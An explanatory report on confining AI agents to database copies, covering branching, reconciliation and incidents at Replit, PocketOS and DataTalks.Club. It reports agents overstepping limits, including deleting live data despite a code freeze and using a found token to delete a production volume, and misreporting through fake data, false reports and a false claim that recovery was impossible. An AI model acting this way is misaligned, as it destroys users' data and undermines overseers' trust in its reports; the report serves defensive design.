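# Letting AI agents work on copies of a database instead of the live data: benefits, limits and reconciliation

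## How a copied database is meant to contain an agent's mistakes

A database is an organized store of records, such as a shop's orders or a bank's balances, that many people and programs read and change at once. Companies have begun to let AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, change these records as well as read them. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the benefits of automation build up slowly over many successes, while a failure such as a deleted production database happens all at once and is hard to reverse. One safeguard is to have the agent work on a copy of the database, so that a person or program can check the result before the changes go to the database that real users depend on.

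### Tables, rules and transactions

Most business databases are relational, which means they hold their data in tables. *Concepts*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used open-source database system PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. For example, an imaginary shop has a products table with 20,000 rows, one per product, and columns for the product number, name, supplier and price. Its orders table has one row per order.

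The product number is the primary key of the products table, which means that it is never empty and no two rows share it. Software that compares two versions of the table can use this key to match each product's rows. The price column has a constraint, a rule that the database enforces on every write. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* uses much the same example, a check that the price is greater than zero. It also describes a foreign key, a rule that here prevents anyone from recording an order for a product number missing from the products table. The database returns an error if a write would break either rule. The tables, columns and rules make up the schema, which doesn't include the rows, and a script that changes the schema is called a migration.

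Database constraints stop some of an agent's mistakes without a copy, but only those that someone wrote a rule against. For example, a rule that prices must be greater than zero would not stop an agent from pricing a 30-dollar kettle at 30 cents.

Databases also have an older protection against half-finished work, the transaction, which is a group of commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. The tutorial in the PostgreSQL manual uses the example of a bank transfer from Alice to Bob, during which a program that adds up all the balances must see both the debit and the credit, or neither. According to PostgreSQL's *Glossary*, a transaction can end in a commit, which makes the changes permanent and visible to others, or a rollback, which undoes everything since the transaction began.

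Transactions are meant to be short, mostly because long ones delay clean-up. PostgreSQL lets several transactions use the same rows at once by keeping more than one version of a row. An update leaves the old version in place, since a transaction that began earlier may still need it, and a process called vacuuming reclaims the space later. PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming* explains that this process must keep any version that an open transaction might still see. One forgotten transaction on a busy database can therefore make outdated rows pile up until it ends. It also keeps its locks, so other programs have to wait to change the rows it has locked.

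### The agent and its surroundings

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of an agent. A language model reasons about what to do, but it can observe or change anything outside its own record of the session only through tool calls. A tool call might run a database command, edit a file or contact a web service.

This loop is slow by database standards because the model has to generate text between commands. Lyu and colleagues put an agent's unit of work at seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for an ordinary database transaction. Whatever the agent has read also stays unchanged in its record, so if somebody corrects a price a minute after the agent reads it, the agent keeps reasoning from the old price until something prompts it to read again.

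Software teams usually keep several databases. Real users and services read and write the live, or production, database. A staging database imitates production closely, often with a recent copy of its data, so the team can rehearse a release. Programmers try things out in a development database, whose rows may be old or made up. These names don't isolate the databases from each other, so a staging database is safe to break only if an agent working there has no password, network route or tool that reaches production.

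### One task from snapshot to decision

Suppose an import at the example shop mistakenly stored one supplier's 300 prices in cents instead of dollars, so a $12.50 mug is now listed at $1,250. The team asks an agent to correct the prices.

The process starts with a snapshot, a fixed record of the whole database at one moment. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a snapshot to a commit in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. A branch is a writable copy made from the snapshot. It starts out identical to the original and then changes independently. Many current systems create branches by copy-on-write, which means the branch shares all unchanged data with the original and only later changes take up new space.

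The agent connects to the branch and writes a command that divides prices by 100, but fails to restrict it to the one supplier. All 20,000 prices change. Every price is still greater than zero, so no constraint blocks the change. No customers buy from the branch, but on the live database they could have started buying 30-dollar kettles for 30 cents straight away.

Next the team asks for a diff, a list of the rows that differ between two versions. It shows 20,000 changed rows when the task should have changed only 300, so a reviewer can see the mistake without reading the agent's code. The team discards the branch and opens a new one from the same snapshot. On the second attempt the diff has 300 rows, all from the right supplier, with plausible prices. The team decides to promote the work, which means applying it to the live database.

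Branches can also start from other branches, which lets an agent keep the part of its work that succeeded. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for databases that support branching, gives the example of an agent adding loyalty tiers for customers. The agent adds a column for the tier on one branch, then fills it from payment histories on a child of that branch. Test queries show almost every customer in the lowest tier, so the agent returns to the branch with the empty column, opens another child and fills the column using new thresholds. This time the tests pass. That last branch goes into the main database, and the agent deletes the others.

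Systems differ in who makes the final decision. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the versioning layer of Bauplan, a commercial data platform, and presents the whole cycle in a few lines of Python. The script creates a branch from production, runs the agent's data pipeline there, and merges only if the run succeeded and a verification step passed. It also records the state of production beforehand so that it can restore a table afterwards. Agents are meant to propose changes and humans to approve them. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) describes a similar flow in which a verifier first checks the agent's work and a person gives the final confirmation.

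Sheng and colleagues expect this checking to become the bottleneck soon, because agents can explore faster than people can review. In the shop example, that is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because a person who can read a diff of 300 rows will skim when faced with 300,000 rows or 300 diffs a day.

### Why an open transaction is no substitute

Ang and colleagues find transactions on the live database a poor fit for agents, even though a transaction already makes changes private and reversible. The agent could begin one, change the prices, look at the result and roll back if it is bad.

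One problem is that a transaction left open while a model works, or overnight until a reviewer is available, hinders the clean-up of old row versions. It would also keep its locks on the 300 prices, so the shop's own staff could not change them.

An open transaction also has no durable name. It belongs to one connection, nobody else can see its changes, and they are lost if the connection drops. A named branch stays until somebody deletes it, so a colleague can open it the next morning and run a diff.

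Agents often try several solutions to the same problem and compare them. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent looking for a new crew for a delayed flight. The agent has to work out several hypothetical reassignments, each with dozens of updates to various databases, before a human dispatcher picks one. Within a transaction, the agent can set savepoints and roll back to them, but it has to undo one crew plan before it can try the next, so it never has two plans side by side.

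Transactions can still help contain an agent's mistakes. Ang and colleagues found that savepoints work as a fast, lightweight form of branching when the agent can try its options one after another. A transaction may well be enough for a single quick change that nobody else needs to review.

Backups and snapshots are also poor substitutes for a writable copy. Point-in-time recovery returns a database to its state at a chosen past moment, but Gou and colleagues note that it follows a single timeline and cannot keep two writable versions at once. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database for agents that run in a web browser, finds problems with the improvised alternatives. Restoring a full snapshot after each failure is coarse and takes more resources as the data grows. If the relevant rows are copied into a scratch table, someone has to reconcile them by hand, and schema changes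 are not covered. Keeping an undo log in the application amounts to building a second database inside the first.

### Four ways back to the live database

The shop stayed open while the agent worked. Since the snapshot, it has taken 120 new orders, and a manager has corrected two of the wrong prices by hand. The branch contains none of these changes. Reconciliation means bringing a copy and a live database back together after both have changed, and there are four main ways to do it.

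The team can re-run the agent's script on the live database, which works if the live data still resembles the copy. Here, though, the script would divide by 100 two prices that the manager has already corrected. The team can replace the live database with the branch, but that would silently discard everything written to the live database since the branch was made, including the 120 orders. Gou and colleagues warn of the same problem with swapping tables. It can merge rows with software that compares both versions with their starting snapshot and combines the changes, leaving a decision only where the two sides changed a row differently. Or it can repeat the agent's operations on the live database with checks, such as changing a price only if it is still the price the agent read.

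### The claim, and what would count against it

Tagliabue and Greco (2025) built a prototype in which agents repair data pipelines on branches, subject to correctness checks. They conclude in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* that untrusted agents "can operate safely on production data". A more exact version of this strong claim, and one that is easier to test, is that the mistakes of an agent working on a copy do harm only when an error escapes the copy, when an error is promoted to the live data, or when the harm comes from reading data or from an effect outside the database, such as a sent e-mail.

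A copy does not protect the live database from an agent's mistakes if the agent has, or finds, a way to write to it from its working environment.

Errors can reach production in subtler ways than through a careless review. Sheng and colleagues tested their design with a formal model, a small mathematical description that a computer searches for bad outcomes. The search found a failure in which the system permits every step. A pipeline fails halfway through on a temporary branch, leaving one updated table beside outdated ones. The system correctly keeps this mixture out of production and leaves the branch open for debugging. Another agent then starts its own branch from there and later merges it into production, bringing the mixed tables with it.

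Promotion can also let through a fault when neither of two agents made a mistake. Lyu and colleagues observed such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that deploys and runs programs on them. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of a program. Another was setting up a test deployment to match one of those services, and had read the version just before the repair. Both reported success, but the cluster ended up with a new deployment of the faulty version. Lyu and colleagues argue that separate copies and a merge at the end would not have prevented this, because the agents had changed different objects and the merge would have had no overlap to flag.

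Working on a copy does not prevent the remaining harms. Ang, Huang and colleagues distinguish state safety, which branching protects, from data safety, which depends on controlling where information may flow. An agent that leaks customer addresses does the same damage whether it read them from the original or from a branch. Discarding the branch also does not recall an e-mail the agent has sent. Ang, Huang and colleagues call database branching necessary but not sufficient, because agents also use files, running processes and outside services.

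Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, can branch an entire database from any point in its history, as Gou and colleagues point out. Lyu and colleagues' more basic objection, that much live state cannot be copied for an agent at all, is therefore too sweeping when applied to production databases. It does hold for a running cluster or another company's payment service.

Some more invented numbers show how the parts of the claim fit together. Say the shop gives its agent 1,000 tasks. In 50 of them the agent makes a damaging change to the data, and in 5 others it sends customers a wrong e-mail. With direct access to the live database, all 55 do harm. With a copy, suppose that in 2 of the 50 the agent finds a production password and damages the live database anyway. The other 48 bad changes stay on branches until promotion, where the checks catch 42 and miss 6. The 5 e-mails go out as before.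 The total is 2 + 6 + 5 = 13 harmful tasks instead of 55. In general:

harm = e + m × (E − e) + x

Here E is the number of damaging changes, e the number that escape the copy, m the share of the rest that get through the checks at promotion, and x the number of harms from reading and external effects. If the team approves everything it sees, m is 1 and the total is 55 again, so the copy has only delayed the damage. If the checks are perfect, m is 0 and 7 harms remain, a number that better review of database changes cannot reduce.

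The formula counts only the agent's mistakes, so it leaves out damage caused by promotion itself, which can happen even when the agent's work is faultless. All 300 of the shop's repaired prices were correct, but replacing the live database with that branch would still have lost 120 orders.

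## Replit: an agent confined to a development database

Replit runs a website where people build and publish apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. Until the summer of 2025, the agent and the published app used the same database. That July, the agent wiped one customer's data, and Replit responded by giving each app a development database for the agent and a separate live one. Routine publishing applies schema changes from the development database to the live one but never transfers rows.

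### The deletion in July 2025

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for the business-software industry. He posted daily about his project on X. By July 17, the eighth day, he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from his company, SaaStr, mentions eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the database anyway. In a reply quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent put the loss at records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies.

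When Lemkin pressed for an explanation, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission after the database appeared to be empty, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The command's name suggests a schema push, in which a tool compares the schema in the app's code with the database and changes the database to match. Prisma, which makes such a tool, warns in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* that these commands are for development and will delete any data that no longer fits the schema. For example, if the code lists only products and orders but the database also has a suppliers table, a push can delete that table and all its data.

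This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an agent whose other statements that week were often false. It also doesn't explain why the database looked empty before the push. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

The freeze could not block the command because it was only a written instruction to the model. The agent's database connection still allowed it to change or delete anything. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had never imagined that the app's preview and its development work shared a single database.

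The agent also wrongly said that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a post in which Lemkin says the rollback worked. Fortune describes a manual recovery and heise online mentions a backup, so the method is unclear, but the data was recoverable according to all three.

Replit had announced a suitable rollback feature two months earlier. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes it on the website of Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases. Each checkpoint recorded the code and the database's state together, so a user could restore both at once. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, explained afterwards that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. The agent's false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion because, by SaaStr's account, it nearly prevented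 the recovery. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged that answer.

The lasting damage seems to have been modest. heise online says the app was a demonstration, although its data was real, and puts the loss at about 100 hours of work. Lemkin had spent roughly that long on the whole project, and the data was recovered, so the true loss was probably smaller.

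### Two databases for each app

Masad wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised an automatic split between development and live databases, and a planning mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. Replit soon released the split in beta. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that the old design's single shared database made changes simple but put deployments at risk.

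A program finds its database through a connection string, an address that usually includes a username and password. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, Replit currently stores this string as `DATABASE_URL`, with one value in the agent's sessions and another in the published app. The same code therefore reaches the development database when the agent runs it and the live database when a customer uses the app.

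The agent can create and change tables in the development database. It can view live data only through a read replica, a read-only copy that follows the live database with a short delay. This helps when a user asks why a particular order looks wrong. The replica protects live data from changes much more reliably than Lemkin's freeze because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. However, the agent can still read customers' details.

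The barrier covers only databases that Replit manages. An app may be writing to an outside database instead if the user stored that database's connection string among the app's secrets. Some older apps may also still use one database for both development and production, and Replit tells users how to check by comparing the two addresses. Copying an app used to copy its database connection too, which created one group of shared databases. Replit shut those down on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after the incident.

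### From development to the live database

Suppose the agent adds a gift-message column to the example shop's orders table. When the owner publishes the new version, the tool drizzle-kit compares the development and live databases and generates the commands to update the live one's structure. Thom calls this approach deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same commands. The migration therefore doesn't depend on a language model's output.

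Replit then flags any command that could remove data. The owner can try out the app in a preview, a temporary copy of the live environment with the migration already applied. Replit changes the live database only after the owner approves, and may have to stop the app briefly while it does so.

This process moves no rows, so it avoids one problem with replacing the live database. The shop's 120 new orders stay where they are, however long the agent works.

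The drawback is that the agent develops the schema on what Replit describes as test data, dummy records and small datasets. The shop might have five invented customers in the development database and 8,000 real ones in the live database. Whether a schema change succeeds often depends on the data already in the tables, so a change that worked for the agent can still fail when the owner publishes it.

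### Schema changes that depend on the rows

A new rule might forbid two customers from sharing an e-mail address. The five test customers all have different addresses, so the development database accepts the rule. But one of the 8,000 real customers registered in 2023 and again in 2025 with the same address, so the live database rejects it. Somebody now has to decide which of her accounts to keep and where to put the orders from the other one, because a schema change can't settle that.

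Required columns cause a similar problem. The agent can easily add a required "country" column to a customers table that is empty in development. The live table has 8,000 rows, and without a default value the database has nothing to put in the new column, so it returns an error. An obvious fix is to make "United States" the default, but the migration then records the shop's 900 Canadian customers as American. This is worse than the error, which would at least have led someone to investigate.

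Changing a column's data type can also fail. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one user wanted to turn a live text column into an enum, a type that allows only a fixed list of values. If the real rows contain, for example, "shipped", "Shipped" and "sent", someone has to convert them to the permitted values first. The user, who had worked with databases since 1989, would normally have written a script to change the type and the data together, in step with the new code, but could find no place for one in Replit's process.

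Live databases were still in beta when that user wrote. Owners can now test a migration before approving it, but a comparison of two schemas still doesn't include instructions for converting "sent" into "shipped".

Renaming a column is more dangerous, because the wrong migration succeeds. Suppose the agent renames the "phone" column to "mobile". When drizzle-kit compares the databases, "phone" is missing from one and "mobile" from the other. Either of these migrations would remove the difference:

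```sql
-- Keeps the phone numbers
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile;

-- Deletes the phone numbers
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN mobile text;
```

Both produce a table with the same columns, but the second leaves the phone number empty for all 8,000 customers. The two schemas alone don't determine which migration is right, so drizzle-kit prompts the user in ambiguous cases, as Mintlify's *Drizzle Kit* explains. Replit warns that the data is lost unless the user confirms the rename. The user may not recognize either column name, because the agent chose them. The mistake would be visible in the preview, but only on a page that shows phone numbers.

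### What publishing leaves behind

Publishing applies changes to tables, columns, indexes, constraints, views and row-level security policies, which control the rows each user may see. It doesn't copy functions or procedures (code stored in the database), triggers (which run such code automatically when a row changes), domains (data types with their own rules) or grants (permissions to use particular tables). It has only limited support for roles, the database accounts that hold those permissions.

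These omissions matter most when they don't cause an error message. Suppose the agent writes a trigger that lowers a product's stock count whenever somebody orders it. The tests pass in development. After publishing, the live database has the stock column but not the trigger, so the shop keeps taking orders while the count stays the same. The shop may find out only after it has sold products it doesn't have. A missing grant is easier to notice because the program that needs it can't open the table.

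A new release doesn't copy rows to the live database either. If the agent creates a table of shipping rates and adds twelve rows, the live database receives an empty table. In another forum thread, *Database Sync after deployment*, a user noticed that starting data was missing from the live database. The reply explained that a new release can carry over tables and columns but not the data entered in development. Owners of apps on Replit's older infrastructure can copy their development rows once, when they first create a live database. Replit advises them to do so only if the data is safe to use in the live app, since it may include test accounts and unfinished content.

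Users can add missing pieces by running commands in SQL, the standard database language, directly on the live database, though Replit describes this method as unsupported and offers limited help with it. Others write their own migration scripts. One poster in the thread on moving and updating databases had 84 tables in development and 71 in production, and a script that would add the missing 13 when the app started. The poster had set an option to ignore Replit's own migrations, but a dialog about conflicting schemas appeared anyway. The request for approval offered little protection because the poster could not tell whether pressing "Submit" would change the live database.

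### Separate histories, separate rollbacks

Before the split, one rollback could restore both the code and the whole database. According to Soto, Replit previewed an old checkpoint by asking Neon for a branch of the database at the exact time of the checkpoint, connecting a temporary copy of the app to it, and loading the code from the same moment. If the user chose to go back for good, that branch replaced the current database.

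Checkpoints now cover only the development side, so a rollback leaves the live database unchanged. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that a rollback returns the files, the development database and the agent's memory to the same earlier moment. Restoring the memory is sensible because an agent that still had a record of creating a table might write code for a table that no longer exists.

Replit relies on point-in-time recovery for live data. Recovery is on by default with a seven-day window, and the owner can restore the database to any second within that window. Users on most paid plans can also schedule daily backups.

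Unlike a development rollback, restoring the live database can erase customers' orders. If an error damages the products table at 10:00 and the owner restores the database at 15:00 to its state just before the error, the shop loses five hours of orders. Replit warns that after a restore the owner can go further back but not forward again. To keep those orders, the owner can instead open the earlier data in a read-only view, look up the old prices and re-enter them in the current database.

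The two histories can also get out of sync. Suppose the owner publishes a version that deletes a column, then rolls back the code. The old code needs the column, but the live database still lacks it. To undo both, the owner has to restore the live database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

### What the split would have prevented

SaaStr's account concludes that the new arrangement would have prevented the deletion entirely. That is right if the records had been in a separate live database, because the agent's command would have reached only the development database. But an app gets a live database only when its owner publishes it, and The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for Lemkin's quickly built project. If a user today loads 1,206 real records into an unpublished app, the records go into the development database, where the agent can delete them.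 If it did, the user would need a checkpoint rollback, as in 2025.

The split also does not address the fake data, the false reports or the wrong answer about recovery. Replit's remedy for the wrong answer was to give the agent access to the relevant documentation. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted it would enforce a code freeze.

Some deletions can still reach live data through publishing. If the agent empties a development table, the live rows are safe, because publishing doesn't copy changes to rows. If it deletes the table, the next release will propose deleting the live table too. Replit flags this, and the user decides whether to approve it. In the earlier formula, separating the databases greatly reduces e, the number of damaging changes that escape the copy. But m, the share that gets through the checks, still depends largely on users who may have chosen Replit because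 they can't write code.

The agent also writes the program that uses the live database after publishing. A bug in that program that saves every discount twice would damage live rows. The owner can catch this in the preview, but drizzle-kit won't flag it because the schema hasn't changed.

This process doesn't work for changes to existing live rows, such as correcting the shop's 300 wrong prices. The agent can't write to the live database, and prices it corrects in development stay there. Somebody has to switch on editing in Replit's database tool and change the live prices by hand, or run a command in the live database's SQL console. With 300 prices to change, most people would probably ask the agent for a command and paste it in. If the development database holds twenty test products, all from the same supplier, a command that isn't restricted to that supplier will give the right result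 there, but in the live console it would divide all 20,000 prices by 100.

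## PocketOS: an agent working in a test environment deletes the live database

Replit's agent could wipe its customer's data because it worked on the same database as the app. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, had a separate staging environment, but its agent still deleted the live database while working there on April 24, 2026. The agent found a key to the company's hosting account and used it to delete the disk that held the data, without ever logging in to the database.

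### From a staging task to a deleted disk

PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, which hosts apps and databases. Railway keeps a database's files on a volume, a virtual disk that customers can create and delete in a web dashboard. A program can do the same through Railway's API (application programming interface), but its request must include a token, a string of characters that serves as a password.

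The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote it on Saturday, April 25, and said the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", meaning Friday, April 24. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date.

The agent was Cursor, a code-writing tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine staging task, it ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means a wrong password or key. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume. It needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

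Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services. He didn't know it also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion, which by Crane's account took nine seconds, removed the live database's volume and the backups with it.

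When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and Live Science points out that agents sometimes write what will appease the user. Still, the explanation fits how the API worked. The request contained a volume's ID and a token valid for the whole account, so working in staging did not limit what the agent could delete.

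The agent also had written rules. One prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and Crane had added safety rules to the project's configuration. Like Lemkin's code freeze, these rules depended on the model following them.

### The outage and the recovery

On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. The latest backup Crane could use was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation e-mails and Stripe payment records. Stripe was still billing businesses that had joined in the past three months, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

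The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public list of AI incidents, lists a 30-hour outage. This seems to misread Crane's post. He wrote that after "30+ hours" Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were already working again with the old backup, so they were without any service for at most about 30 hours, but without three months of records for longer.

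Railway recovered the records on April 27, about three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message announcing the recovery. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data back. He says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as the loss of a data center, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups.

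Early reports could not include the recovery, and some later ones still get it wrong. The OECD's entry lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, stated a month later that some recent data was permanently lost.

The recovery probably left some reconciliation to do. The rental businesses had been using the old backup over the weekend, so any bookings they entered there would have been missing from the recovered database.

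### Two accounts of the cause

Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that didn't work, but he criticizes Railway more harshly. He objects that Railway let a single request delete a live volume without confirmation, accepted a token made for domains as authorization for that request, and stored a volume's backups on the volume itself.

Abdelwahab answers that Railway had already built many of the missing protections. If a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before removing it permanently. The agent skipped this delay by calling an older part of the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request.

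The two men disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it gives full control. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and this one had the widest scope available, although he admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace, and a single environment within a project.

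Crane could have chosen a narrower token, but it might not have prevented the deletion. These tokens limit where a program can act, but not what it can do there. Custom domains usually belong to the live service, so a token for changing them would have to work in production, where it could presumably also delete the volume. Crane needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else, but Railway offers roughly that kind of permission only for outside apps that a user has approved.

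Crane's complaint about the backups is fair, although the risk was publicly known. By February 2026, Railway's documentation listed the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A customer, tlonny, had also raised the risk on Railway's forum before the incident, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. This customer often wiped test volumes and feared accidentally wiping the live one and losing its backups too. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion at PocketOS only made the backups look unavailable, but Crane had no way to know that that Saturday.

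### Railway's changes

Railway announced on May 1 in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. It also delays deleting the backups, according to Abdelwahab, and plans to make the scope of each token clearer. Two weeks later, Railway introduced point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL.

The delay would have helped PocketOS a great deal, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion and could have restored the volume himself that afternoon. It would not help the owner of a neglected app who notices after three days. It also would not help when an agent deletes rows through an ordinary database connection, because that does not delete the volume.

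Wiping a volume, which empties it without removing it, is another gap. In May 2026, a customer who had replaced a live volume asked for help on Railway's forum in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The reply explained that the 48-hour period applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping it. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

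Abdelwahab also encourages customers to connect their agents through Railway's MCP server. MCP is a common standard for giving agents tools, and this server offers a fixed set of them and uses short-lived tokens. His claim that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" is too strong, because the PocketOS agent did its damage by going around the tools meant for it. An old token in a file on the same computer would still work, even if the agent had a safer set of tools.

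### Removing the agent's route to production

An agent can reach live data in at least two ways, through the database connection and through the hosting account, which controls the disks and servers the database runs on. Replit closed off the first by giving its agent a different connection string, but PocketOS had left the second open. A read-only database login would not have helped, nor would constraints or transactions, because deleting a disk doesn't go through the database.

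The remedy is credential separation, which means keeping any password or token that works in production out of the agent's working environment. Suppose the example shop runs its agent on a machine that holds only a staging token. If the agent makes the same wrong guess and asks the host to delete the live volume, the host refuses and the shop loses nothing. But the shop has to check everything the agent can read, including files left over from other jobs, because the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it.

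A copy can contain a link to the original. In September 2026 the coding agent Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 of a developer's project files in 103 seconds, although it had been told to change only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes this to a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. The agent was apparently working inside the copy when it followed the link to the real files.

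### Two deletions aimed at the wrong target

In two other cases from 2026 the agent didn't have to find a key, because the user had already given it access to production.

Alexey Grigorev runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes how he lost the platform on the night of February 26. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform treated the platform as if it did not exist and began building a second one.

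Grigorev stopped this and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and then ran Terraform's destroy command, which deletes everything listed in the file. The old file listed the real platform, so the command deleted its servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of students' work. The snapshots Grigorev could see were also gone, but Amazon, the host, found one he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

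Claude had earlier advised him to keep his new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The other case happened on July 28, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the schema on its own. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares schemas. The comparison requires a "shadow" database, a scratch database that Prisma empties and rebuilds by replaying the project's migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

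Prisma emptied all 22 tables. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) adds that two tables disappeared completely because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent stopped, reported the damage unprompted and admitted fault. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

A list of forbidden commands might not have prevented this, since few people would think to ban one called "diff". In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev similarly argues that limiting access matters more than blocking each dangerous command. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He is also considering separate Amazon accounts for development and production.

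The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club and the one in the July case were all trying to delete or reset something disposable: a staging volume, some duplicates and a scratch database. This risk is a side effect of working on copies. People make copies to throw them away, so an agent that uses them will delete databases routinely, and each time it could name the wrong one.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

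If the shop's agent divides all 20,000 prices by 100, a backup on the same volume as the database is good enough, because the volume is intact. Deleting the volume would delete that backup too, so the shop also needs one stored somewhere else.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both got their data back from copies that only the host could see. The customers could not delete those copies, so neither could an agent using their credentials. But neither customer knew that the copies existed, and it would be unwise to count on them. A law professor had similar luck in November 2026, when Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross reports that they survived only in Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

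Customers can arrange such backups themselves. In its guide, Railway recommends a daily dump, a file containing the whole database, and warns that only dumps stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. It suggests keeping them in a separate Railway storage bucket or with another company. Using another company looks safer, because an agent with a token for the whole Railway account might be able to delete the bucket too.

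A backup may also not work. Grigorev now has a program that builds a database from the latest backup every night at about 3 a.m. and runs a simple query on it. If the query succeeds, the program stops the database but keeps it until the next night's database passes the same check. He therefore knows the backup works, and he has a recent copy ready to start.

Even a good nightly backup lacks the orders placed since it ran. PocketOS's own backup was much older, and the company would have lost three months of bookings if Railway had not had a separate copy.

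### How often agents delete live data

Nobody knows how common these accidents are. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, had Claude Opus 4.7 sort them, and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system did direct harm without any outside attacker. They classify 65 incidents as deletions, but these include lost files, code and cloud resources as well as databases.

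The figures are rough. The study's three main categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither total. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies don't disclose many of their incidents, and they are probably right. The DataTalks.Club case, for example, is public because Grigorev chose to write about it.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp increase from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. The increase doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous, because nobody counts the tasks that went well, so the 188 cases can't be turned into a rate. If agents did ten times as many tasks and caused five times as many deletions, the risk per task would have halved. Halamish and Tokarev also don't separate agents that were supposed to be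 working on a copy from those with direct access to live data, so we can't tell from their figures how much safer a copy makes an agent.

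## BranchBench: what it costs to give agents many copies

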